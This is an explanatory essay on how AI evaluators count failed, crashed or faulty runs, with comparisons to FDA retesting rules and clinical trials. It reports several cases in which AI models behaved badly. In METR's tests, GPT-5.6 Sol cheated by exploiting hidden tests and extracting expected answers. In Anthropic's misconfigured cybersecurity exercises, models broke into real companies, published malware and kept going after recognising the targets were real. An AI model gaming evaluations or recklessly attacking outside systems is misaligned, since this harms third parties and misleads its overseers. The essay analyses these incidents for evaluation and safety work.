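If investigators find clear evidence of a laboratory error (an "assignable cause"), the laboratory invalidates the result, replaces it with a retest, and keeps the original data on file with an explanation. If they find no such error, the manufacturer's quality unit opens a full investigation, which covers the production records and may include retests of the same sample, often by a second analyst. The manufacturer should set the maximum number of retests in advance and not change it in response to the results. FDA inspectors found firms that repeated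 a test until it passed and then ignored the failure, a practice the agency calls "testing into compliance".

When nobody can find a laboratory error, passing retests don't give a scientific basis for discarding the original failure. The manufacturer should report all of the results, but it may still release the batch. In FDA's example, the first reading is 89.5%, seven retests fall between 98.8% and 99.1%, and the production records show nothing unusual. After a full investigation, the quality unit might reasonably conclude that the other evidence outweighs the first reading and that this reading didn't reflect the batch, but it stays in the record.

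Averaging the readings would hide the difference between strong and weak evidence. Readings of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, and so do readings of 80%, 85% and 105%. FDA notes that the closely grouped readings tend to confirm the original failure, while the scattered ones may not be reliable at all.

Much of this reasoning appeared earlier in a court case against Barr Laboratories, a maker of generic drugs. The government accused Barr of releasing batches that had failed their tests. Barr had once dismissed failing results simply because the retests passed. By the time of the ruling, it investigated failures first. If it found no cause, two more analysts retested the sample, and Barr released the batch if both retests passed and the average of all three readings was within the limits.

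In *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc* (Wolin, 1993), Judge Alfred Wolin rejected this two-out-of-three rule. He held that the right amount of retesting depends on the history of the product and the batch, and that a company can't set it with a single formula. Experts had pointed out that Barr's rule would pass a batch with readings of 89%, 91% and 91%. Under Wolin's ruling, a manufacturer using past batches to show that its process was reliable could exclude only results that an investigation had traced to an analyst's or operator's error, and passing retests were not enough to exclude a result.

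Wolin also separated laboratory errors from mistakes on the factory floor and flaws in the manufacturing process. The batch itself may be fine only if the error occurred in the laboratory. For AI evaluations, the corresponding distinction is between a fault in the test and an error by the model.

The government argued that a single failing reading should disqualify a batch unless the manufacturer could invalidate the reading, but Wolin rejected this as extreme. He thought it unrealistic to expect a laboratory always to find the analyst's mistake, and he accepted that enough passing retests could overcome an unexplained failure if the retesting procedure had a fixed end. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Orders Drug Recall at Barr Laboratories* (1993), he ordered a recall of batches of seven medicines but refused to shut the company down temporarily.

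FDA revised its guide for laboratory inspections to reflect the ruling, according to *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms* in the trade publication Pink Sheet. A consent order later required Barr to report out-of-specification results to FDA, and Pink Sheet notes that the only exception was for results clearly documented as laboratory error. Barr therefore also had to report results whose cause was inconclusive.

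AI evaluators can't adopt the procedure unchanged. A chemist who retests a well-mixed sample with a precise method expects nearly the same reading, so a ten-point gap suggests that something went wrong. Agents often pass and fail the same task with nothing broken, so a passing rerun is much weaker evidence of a fault. FDA says that statistical tests for outliers don't apply when the laboratory wants to measure the product's variability, and an agent's reliability is that kind of quantity.

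The FDA procedure also gives most passing results less scrutiny than failing ones. A result outside the limits triggers an investigation, but an error that makes a bad batch look good usually doesn't. The agency does want routine instrument checks, and it advises caution about passing results close to the limit.

### METR's three kinds of failure

METR's guidelines of 2024 were an early attempt at a comparable rule for AI agents. They were for tests of dangerous capabilities, and their aim was to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work on its training, prompts and tools. Someone who stole a model might do that work, so METR didn't want the score to depend on obstacles that were easy to remove. It divided failures into three kinds:

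- A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, a wrong time limit and a refusal on ethical grounds.
- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept.
- A trade-off has an easy fix for the task at hand that might cause trouble elsewhere. One example is an agent that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget.

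Evaluators were to correct spurious failures during the test by repairing the cause and rerunning the task, patching the problem and letting the agent continue, or counting the run as a success. They could try to reduce real failures beforehand on a separate set of practice tasks, but had to accept any that remained. They could handle trade-offs in either of these ways.

The term "spurious" covers more than faults. It includes refusals, which come from the tested model, so they aren't defects in the test. METR overrode refusals because it judged that a small amount of retraining would probably remove them, which matters if the model is stolen. An evaluator who makes this adjustment is estimating what someone could make the model do rather than reporting what it did, and the report should say so.

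Calling a real failure spurious makes the model look more capable than it is. METR's *Resources*, the page that introduced the guidelines, acknowledges this risk and adds that misclassified failures can also lead to underestimates. The guidelines deliberately leaned towards higher scores. Under them, evaluators could not use their discretion over exclusions and reruns to lower the total, and a significant drop after such changes counted as evidence of gaming. Evaluators could alter and rerun a task because of a suspicious success only if they found a clear bug that made it differ from its specification, or if new human attempts showed that it had become easier than originally measured.

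This bias is defensible for a dangerous-capability test because it makes false reassurance less likely. On an ordinary benchmark, the same rules would let a developer turn its model's failures into passes while protecting the model's successes, so the stricter standard should apply to dismissing failures.

It's unclear how well the categories would work in practice. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave differently, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses. Its later downward correction for GPT-5.4 suggests that it doesn't treat every fall in a score as gaming.

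### Five hard cases

**A timeout** is a fault if the model had less time than it was supposed to have. METR counted incorrect time limits as infrastructure bugs, along with delays from queues and rate limits when the task was sensitive to them. The harness should log how long the agent spent waiting for the server. If the limit was 60 minutes and the log shows a ten-minute stall, the agent had only 50 minutes to work, and the lost time could have changed the result. A timeout still counts as the model's failure if the agent had the full hour and spent it on a hopeless approach.

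More generous time limits lead to fewer of these disputes. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a flat limit of eight hours, which frontier models now rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 had sometimes timed out. It used 21.6 billion tokens (the units of text that models read and write) on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. This suggests that the timeouts came from how the model works, though the benchmark's maintainers also saw large variation in how long it took.

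A refusal is normally a result. In a safety test it may be the behaviour the evaluators hoped to see, and in a coding benchmark it means the model didn't do the work. It becomes a fault if something other than the tested model refused, such as a separate filter that the evaluators had meant to switch off. Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 because of refusals, which changed the benchmark for every model. Voiding only one model's refused runs would raise that model's score by removing tasks it had declined.

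An empty output alone reveals almost nothing about the cause, but the provider's error code and the number of tokens generated will usually show whether the provider cut off the reply or the model used up its output allowance. Errors from exceeding the output limit are among the main ones left in Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Sonnet 5 had trouble staying within its limit. The maintainers hadn't enabled a setting that allows 128,000 output tokens, and they say enabling it may help. If the test plan had specified that setting, its absence would be a configuration fault. If the plan specified the lower limit, the failures still count, though a developer can argue for a different test next time.

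**A container crash triggered by the model** is the hardest case, because the model and the configuration may both have contributed. One Terminal-Bench task requires a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Anthropic found that some models begin by installing a large set of data science packages. Under tight memory limits, the container runs out of memory before these models write any of the solution. Other models implement the mathematics using only Python's standard library and stay within the limit.

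If the container had the memory that the test specified, the model's approach needed too much memory, and the failure counts. The failures on Anthropic's cluster are harder to classify. Its strict setting enforced the benchmark's recommended figures, but the official leaderboard used a more lenient system that tolerated temporary excesses. When a brief spike in memory use ended a run on Anthropic's cluster, there is a good case for dismissing the failure if the score is meant to be comparable with the leaderboard. The case is weaker if Anthropic only wanted to know how the model performs with limited memory.

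**A correct answer that the scorer was not written to accept** meets all four conditions once someone shows it is correct. The evidence should come from the task's instructions, because a reviewer who starts from the answer may loosen the requirements until it fits. It helps if the reviewer doesn't know which model wrote the answer. Nothing went wrong in the run itself, so the remedy is to correct the scorer and rescore.

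Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show whether a change requires evaluators to rerun the models or only regrade existing runs. Changes to a task's instructions, tools or resources require a rerun, while changes to the scorer require regrading. Regrading should include the runs that passed, because a scorer that was too strict about one kind of answer may have been too lenient about another.

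## How affected runs and defective tasks are counted

Evaluators can regrade a finished run after repairing the scorer, but a run that crashed halfway may leave nothing to grade, and they still have to decide how to count it. They face a similar decision when a whole task turns out to be defective, and that decision affects every model that attempted the task.

### The options and what they assume

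In the safety test of 100 runs, the reviewers found faults in 16: 12 of the 20 failing runs and 4 of the 80 passing ones. The developer needs a failure rate below 10%.

| What the evaluators do with the 16 runs | What they assume | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original verdicts | The faults changed no verdict | 20% |
| Void them | The model would have failed them about as often as the other 84 | 9.5% |
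| Count them as passes | The model would have passed them all | 8% |
| Count them as failures | The model would have failed them all | 24% |
| Rerun them | New attempts are fair replacements for the old ones | 8% to 24% |
| Rescore them | The runs were sound and only the scorer was wrong | 8% to 24% |

The other 84 runs contain 8 failures. If nobody knows how the 16 runs would have ended on a sound test, the failure rate for all 100 is at least 8% and at most 24%. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of runs with an unknown result, here 16 percentage points.

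The bounds fall on either side of the 10% limit, so they alone can't show that the model meets it. Two failures among the 16 runs would bring the rate to exactly 10%, so the developer would need a reason to think the model would have failed at most one. The bounds also don't account for how much the result would vary by chance if the developer repeated the whole test.

Knowing the cause of a fault can narrow the bounds on the failure rate. A crash can end a run before the model commits a prohibited act, but it can't undo one already committed. If all 16 faults were crashes, the 12 failures would stand and only the 4 passes would be in doubt. The failure rate would then be between 20% and 24%, and the model would fail to meet the limit either way.

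Voiding the affected runs has the same effect as giving them the average result of the other runs. This is reasonable if the faults occurred at random. That assumption was apparently a poor one for Anthropic's memory-limited containers, which mostly crashed on tasks that the model would have failed anyway.

Rerunning replaces the assumption with new data if the evaluators have fixed the fault, but it doesn't correct a biased choice of which runs to repeat. If the faults in the example were harmless and the model's true failure rate is 20%, repeating these 16 runs would produce about 3 failures, for an overall failure rate of about 11%.

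Rescoring works when the answer key was wrong, but not when the fault changed what the model did, for example because a broken tool gave it false information early in the run.

Counting every crash on a capability benchmark as a failure suits an evaluator who wants to know how well the whole system works. Counting affected runs as successes gives a deliberately high estimate of capability, which is why METR's early guidelines allowed it for spurious failures in dangerous-capability tests.

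An evaluator can also report several counts so readers can see how much the result depends on the counting method. But a release decision has to rest on one count, and a developer that chooses it after seeing them all can choose the 9.5% figure.

### The comparison with clinical trials

Clinical trials have a similar problem when patients miss doses, stop taking a drug or receive the wrong one. In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, whatever they actually took. In a per-protocol analysis, they include only patients who followed the trial protocol.

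Intention-to-treat and per-protocol analyses can give very different results. Suppose a trial assigns 100 patients to an ineffective drug and 100 to a placebo, and 20 patients in each group die. The 20 sickest patients in the drug group stop taking the drug because they can't tolerate it, and 10 of them die. Everyone in the placebo group follows the plan. Under intention-to-treat, the death rate is 20% in both groups. Under per-protocol, it is 12.5% with the drug (10 of 80) and 20% with the placebo, so the drug appears to save lives.

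Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start of the trial, apart from chance differences. Removing patients afterwards can undo this similarity if they left for reasons related to their health. Researchers therefore usually prefer an intention-to-treat analysis for the main result of a trial that tests whether a drug works, and often report a per-protocol analysis alongside it.

For the 100-run safety test, the intention-to-treat figure is 20%, which includes every completed run whether or not the reviewers found a fault, and the per-protocol figure is 9.5%. The analogy to clinical trials is a good argument for keeping a run that finished despite a fault, because its outcome is known. A run that crashed before the model did anything is more like a patient who moved away and never reported back. Under intention-to-treat, researchers must count that patient without knowing the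 outcome, so they have to make an assumption or give bounds.

A trial also compares two groups, while many AI evaluations estimate a single rate. Suppose one model can solve 80% of a benchmark's tasks and another can solve 60%, and the harness crashes in a random 10% of runs. If the evaluator counts crashes as failures, the scores fall to 72% and 54%. The ranking is still right, but both scores are too low, which matters if the evaluator wants to know what either model can do. The ranking may also be wrong if one model's runs crash more often than the other's.

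Counting every patient in a drug trial, including those who never took the drug, tends to make the drug look less effective, which guards against approving a useless one. But it also tends to make a harmful drug look less harmful, so it isn't always the cautious choice. Similarly, counting crashed runs as passes in a safety test makes a harmful model look less harmful. AI evaluators can also repair the harness and give the model the same task from the same starting point, an option trial researchers usually lack.

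### What the testing software does with errors

Software settings often determine what first happens to a broken run. By default, Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, stops the whole evaluation at the first run with an error. The evaluator can instead set a threshold, such as 10% of the runs or five runs, or set Inspect never to stop. Runs with errors then get no score and drop out of the average, in effect voiding them. With a 10% threshold, an evaluation can finish with a tenth of its results missing, and its lowest and highest possible scores would be 10 percentage points apart.

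Evaluators can also have Inspect repeat a run after an error, up to a set number of times. UK AISI warns that these retries can shift the distribution of results. Suppose a model takes a sound approach to a task half the time and otherwise takes one that crashes the harness. Without retries, its expected score is 50% if crashes count as failures and 100% if crashed runs are left unscored. With three retries, it fails only if it takes the bad approach four times in a row, so its expected score is about 94%.

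The right figure depends on why the approach crashed the harness. If the approach would have overwhelmed any reasonable machine, the model caused the problem and 50% is correct. If a bug in the harness stopped an approach that would have worked, 50% is too low. The Inspect framework records the original errors, so evaluators can compare retried runs with the rest, as UK AISI advises. But a difference between the two groups doesn't prove that the retries inflated the score, because the tasks that trigger errors may be easier or harder than the others.

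Inspect's optional setting for scoring unfinished runs applies only after any retries have run out. UK AISI offers it for tests in which a crash is a meaningful outcome. The errors still count towards the threshold for failing an evaluation, so Inspect can mark an evaluation as failed even if every run has a score.

The distinction between an error and a limit also affects the count. According to UK AISI's *Errors and Limits*, runs that reach their limit on time, messages or tokens still get a score, which is nearly always "incorrect". The same slow server could therefore void a run if the connection breaks, or cause a failure if time runs out first. Inspect also has a "working limit", which excludes time spent waiting for the provider or for shared resources. Inspect can't exclude every wait with a few providers' software, so models from those providers may get less working time under the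 same limit.

When a provider's content filter stops a reply, the run continues by default and the scorer grades whatever the agent produced. An evaluator can instead treat these refusals as errors. If errors are also unscored, this setting excludes the refused runs from the results, which favours models that refuse often.

When the whole evaluation crashes, Inspect normally reruns the runs that were in progress. An agent that hangs on the same task every time could cause endless reruns, so the evaluator may have Inspect close the hung runs as errors and finish without them. An optional cap on how many runs Inspect can close this way keeps the evaluator from mistaking a large outage for a few stuck tasks.

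Infrastructure failures can affect a large share of runs. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) excluded about 27% of Terminal-Bench runs from one analysis for this reason. The exclusion was reasonable because they wanted to know how agents fail when the infrastructure works. If they had used the remaining runs to estimate a pass rate for all runs, the lower and upper bounds would have been about 27 percentage points apart, because the excluded runs could all have failed or all have passed.

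### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR's estimate of the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted one group of runs. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the standard procedure. An agent attempts more than a hundred software tasks, six times each. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a human needs for the task, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. It restarts runs when the infrastructure breaks. It searches the transcripts for cheating with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people review the flagged runs before METR settles their scores.

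METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness, a basic loop of reasoning and tool use. For example, the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about one task's hidden tests, and on another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

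METR's standard rule counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimated time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours.

The highest and lowest estimates work like the bounds in the 100-run example. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieved within the rules, but the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if the exploits hadn't been available. Counting cheating as success assumes that the model would have solved all of them. The environments contained defects, but the model exploited them, so METR had good reason not to excuse those runs as it would a crash.

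Discarding the runs in which the model cheated removed the data that METR most needed. Suppose a task takes an expert 20 hours. If the model cheats in four of its six runs and fails the other two, discarding the four leaves only two failures. If it cheats in all six, the task drops out of the analysis. METR reports that it had no data left for several informative long tasks.

Long tasks matter most for a capable model because it already solves most of the short ones. The 50% point depends on where the model starts to fail, and without data from that region METR has to extend the curve from shorter tasks. Small differences in the results on those shorter tasks can then change the estimate greatly. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

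METR's standard rule determined which of the three estimates it would normally report, so METR didn't have to choose one after seeing them all. The rule also made the 11.3-hour estimate comparable with METR's results for earlier models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts that estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's.

Reviewers have to decide from the transcripts which runs were cheating, so the rule couldn't determine this. METR also thinks the harness's prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. A clearer instruction might therefore have changed the estimate under the same counting rule.

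The rule also didn't make the measurement reliable. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust and considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours. The interval of 5 to 40 hours applies only if cheating counts as failure. It doesn't include the uncertainty about that choice, which was much larger in this case.

METR had to judge the risk from other evidence. Based on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. This was better than relying on the 11.3-hour estimate from the standard rule, which was the lowest estimate and the one a developer would prefer in a dangerous-capability test. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change any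 of its conclusions.

The treatment of cheating mattered less for GPT-5.4, whose estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6. OpenAI says the revised estimate accounted only for results without reward hacking, its term for this kind of cheating. This could mean METR discarded the other runs or counted them as failures, though its standard practice suggests it counted them as failures. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement. Publishing both totals is an easy way to show how much it depends.

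### Leaving whole tasks out

Evaluators sometimes exclude a task because it won't run on their machines. The Decoder reports that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and attributed the gap to "infrastructure challenges". Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives 477 tasks for GPT-5 and 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic later fixed the problems and used all 500 tasks.

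The 23 missing tasks make up 4.6% of the benchmark. If a model solved 75% of the other 477, its score on all 500 would be between 71.6% and 76.2%, depending on how many of the 23 it could solve. This range is small compared with large differences between models, but the missing tasks could change the order of two models a couple of points apart.

Epoch AI excludes 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its own infrastructure, often because their tests need network access or their software versions are incompatible. It calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, if a model solved every remaining task and none of the 16. It expects a much smaller effect because at least 11 of the 16 tasks had a successful run elsewhere, and leaving out all 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

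Excluding a task because of infrastructure problems is easiest to defend if the task's reference solution also fails on the same machines, because the evaluator can check this without looking at any model's score. The repeated figure of 477 suggests that OpenAI used one fixed list, which would be better than choosing exclusions separately for each model, but the matching number doesn't prove that the tasks were the same.

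### When an audit covers only the failures

A task may run without errors and still have a defective test. Evaluators often find such defects after models have produced scores, and the results may determine which tasks they examine. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any defect they reported.

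The reviewers found material defects in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of implementation that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description hadn't requested. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others.
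- The remaining 5.1% had various other defects.

OpenAI audited failures on the benchmark to find out whether they came from the models or the test, and found that many came from the test. The 59.4% of audited problems found to be defective amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. A model that solved every other problem would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure genuine progress.

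The audit can't show how many of the other 362 problems are defective, and the 59.4% shouldn't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that were especially likely to be defective. The sample was also poor for finding tests that accept bad solutions, since those tests tend to produce successes and the problems were chosen based on o3's failures. Removing the 82 problems and recalculating everyone's score would therefore correct many false failures but leave most false passes in place. It would probably also favour o3, because the engineers examined problems that o3 had failed.

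Separately, OpenAI found evidence that scores were inflated. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve as written. In one, the model's reasoning contained details of a later software release, including a parameter that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention. OpenAI concluded that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark rather than correcting them, and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

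SWE-bench Pro had similar problems. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, after an automated review flagged 27.4% and human reviewers identified 34.1%. The defects included tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes, and correcting those tests would lower some scores.

### Auditing every task in Terminal-Bench

Buchanan and colleagues checked all 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including those that models usually passed. One AI agent collected the task files, earlier transcripts and complaints from users. Another diagnosed any defect and proposed a repair, and a third challenged the diagnosis and ran the task's reference solution. Human maintainers decided what to change. Their review was necessary because only 57.1% of the tasks the agents flagged were eventually repaired.

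The final list contained 28 defective tasks, or 31% of the benchmark. Some had more than one kind of defect. In 16, the instructions did not match the tests. Twelve broke because something outside the benchmark changed, such as a software package or a website, and eight had problems with their environment or resources.

Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents, each a combination of model and harness, on the old and repaired versions. Some scores rose by as much as 12 percentage points, while the two weakest agents scored slightly lower. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs did little to help agents that rarely solved hard tasks.

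Because the audit checked every task, it could find mistakes that had raised scores as well as mistakes that had lowered them. Across all the agents, the pass rate rose on 17 of the 28 repaired tasks, fell on 10 and stayed the same on one. Some of the small changes are probably due to chance. The largest rise was from 5% to 80%, on a task whose tests had rejected valid programs. The largest fall was from 53.3% to 36.7%, on a task whose faulty environment had left the scorer with no correct answer to compare against, so it accepted bad work.

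The agents' rankings changed much less than their scores. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. The old benchmark therefore ranked the agents fairly well but was a poor measure of how many tasks they could solve.

The method may still have favoured finding false failures. The agents used complaints and transcripts as evidence, and people are more likely to complain when a test rejects good work than when it accepts bad work. But the audit was much more likely to catch false passes than one that examined only failures.

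Repairs also involve choices that can favour some models. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had earlier released a corrected version of the benchmark. When instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai changed the instructions to state what the tests required. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because stating the requirement gives the agent part of the answer. Z.ai also told agents on five tasks that they couldn't read images directly, which could handicap a model that can. Buchanan and colleagues avoided changes designed for a particular harness. When a repair made a task easier or harder, they documented the change but didn't adjust the task to restore its old pass rate.

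### The regrading of CORE-Bench

In December 2025, Princeton's HAL team, which runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, regraded a result on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the findings of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's own harness and 78% in Anthropic's coding harness, Claude Code. Regrading then raised the 78% to 95%.

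Nicholas Carlini, who submitted the Claude Code runs, had reported several grading errors to the team. The scorer accepted answers within a range based on three runs of each paper's code. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the range left no room for harmless rounding differences. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, and the scorer rejected answers based on reasonable interpretations of them. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers on eight affected tasks by hand and accepted them all. It also removed a ninth task, whose data was no longer available online.

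These are specific defects, and the corrections are probably right. But the team describes checking only the answers that Opus 4.5 gave in Claude Code. In May 2026, that was still the only result on the leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, with a manually validated score, and the other 48 entries showed only their original scores. Any agent that lost a point to the same rounding error would still have that failure counted in its leaderboard score.

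The HAL team argues that many grading errors appear only with capable agents, which find correct methods that the benchmark's designers didn't expect. When the team built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20%, so there were fewer such cases to notice. Weaker agents may well therefore gain less from regrading. The argument is weaker for rounding, which could affect any agent that ran the code correctly.

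The team had planned to start using a private set of papers once an agent passed 80%. The original score of 78% fell just short of that threshold, but the regraded score was well above it.

Regrading only Opus 4.5's answers also makes comparisons between models harder. The next entry on the leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, scored 62.2%. Opus 4.5 leads by about 16 points under the original grading, and by 33 if a reader compares its corrected score with Sonnet's uncorrected one. The leaderboard shows both of Opus 4.5's scores, so readers can use the original for a like-for-like comparison until the team regrades the other agents' answers.

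## When a misconfigured safety test still says something about the model

Regrading can settle whether an agent's answer on CORE-Bench was right. It's harder to decide what to do when a model takes a harmful action in a faulty test, because the fault may not explain the action.

Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to free up space on a test machine where a colleague has mistakenly left a real backup drive plugged in, and the agent deletes the backups. The developer replies that the test was misconfigured. This could mean that the fault made the deletion possible (the opportunity claim), since there would have been no real backups to delete if the drive had been unplugged. It could also mean that the fault explains why the agent deleted them (the behaviour claim), which would be true if the instructions had mistakenly described everything on the machine as disposable.

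A misconfiguration is a reason to dismiss a result as evidence about the model only if it explains the model's behaviour. A harmful action is evidence of carelessness if a careful agent would have been less likely to take it in the same situation. Suppose a model deletes a drive that holds backups. If the instructions called everything disposable, a careful agent would have deleted the backups too, so the deletion is very weak evidence of carelessness. If the instructions didn't mention the drive, a careful agent would probably have asked first, so the deletion is stronger evidence.

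The four conditions for dismissal apply to each result separately, and one run can produce several results. An accidental internet connection that the model didn't cause can meet all four, and it may be a good reason to discard the run as a measure of hacking skill. It justifies discarding the model's actions as a safety finding only if the behaviour claim is also true.

### Anthropic's first explanation

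In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, across three incidents, a model got into a real organisation's systems.

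The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, which measure hacking skill by having a model break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

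Anthropic says the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, and that neither knew about the misconfiguration until the review. Irregular took part in that review and began its own investigation. This account establishes that the misconfiguration gave the models the opportunity to reach those companies, which they could not have done from sealed machines.

Anthropic went further and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (Alignment means that a model acts as its developers intend.) This is a version of the behaviour claim, and there is a reasonable case for it. The prompts gave the models false information and set no limits on where to look for the flag. The models were also instructed to attack something. Cybersecurity exercises often include realistic details, so a convincing website didn't prove that a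 model had left the simulation. A human contestant who trusted the organisers might have made the same mistake, at least at first.

That explanation already fit some of the facts in the July report poorly. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed.

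Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the 141,006 are runs in which a model could have got online. To judge how often the models attacked real systems when they had the chance, a reader would need to know how many runs actually reached outside systems and how many of those ended without an attack.

### How Anthropic changed its interpretation

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) no longer treated the incidents as "operational issues alone". It described a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic still thought the set-up had contributed, because of the false statement about internet access and because the fictional target shared its name with a real website. These positions are compatible, since a fault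 can make a harmful action more likely without fully explaining it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, added a fourth incident, from January, that the first scan had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work because of another harness fault. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between those attempts it broke into a machine that belonged to someone else.

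In the same assessment, Anthropic withdrew its July claim about what the models had believed, which it had based on their written reasoning. It now described two recurring kinds of misaligned behaviour, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and recklessness (continuing the task even when this could cause harm).

Anthropic supports its claim of biased reasoning partly by comparing Mythos 5's judgments during the incident with those of separate copies of the model. Researchers showed the copies each tool output from the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be probable signs of a real system, whereas during the incident the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

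This comparison shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the signs, but it probably overstates the bias. The copies hadn't read the false prompt saying they were in a simulation without internet access. Anyone who read and trusted it would have had some reason to interpret the same outputs differently. To separate the prompt's effect from the model's own bias, researchers have to change the evidence while keeping the rest of the situation the same.

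### Replaying the runs with different evidence

Anthropic did this by resampling. Researchers cut off the transcript of an incident shortly before a harmful action, edited what the model had just seen, and let the same model continue from there many times. They kept the earlier transcript fixed. Depending on the experiment, they varied the signs that a system was real, the information about permission, or the model's own last reasoning. For continuations of several turns, another Claude model simulated the tools' replies, and an automated grader counted how often the behaviour occurred.

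This directly tests the July explanation. If the models attacked because they believed the internet was a simulation, weakening that belief should have made them attack less.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Behaviour counted | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | Actions outside the sandbox | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the permitted targets, just before the next action | Stopping at once | 0% | 90% |
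| Internal research model | Fictitious name in place of the real company's | Stopping within ten turns | 5.5% | 0% |
| Internal research model | Statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | Stopping within ten turns | 5.5% | 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing an established business | Any action against the company | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Banner saying that access was not permitted | Any action against the company | 69% | 23% |
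| Opus 4.7 | Explicit prohibition from the operator | Any action against the company | 69% | 0% |

The Mythos 5 result in the first row is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. The new signs raised the share of continuations mentioning that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside the sandbox about as often as before. At an earlier point in the run, the rate of acting outside the sandbox was between 74% and 89% whether the researchers added signs of reality, added signs of a simulation or changed nothing.

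When the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by the original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. The model therefore mostly held back when the evidence was unambiguous. A careful agent would also have checked or stopped when the evidence was merely strong, but Mythos 5 carried on. This looks like recklessness, and the false prompt doesn't fully explain it.

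Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. The model's run in the exercise lasted more than 1,800 actions, so a better prompt at the start might have been less effective than the 90% figure suggests.

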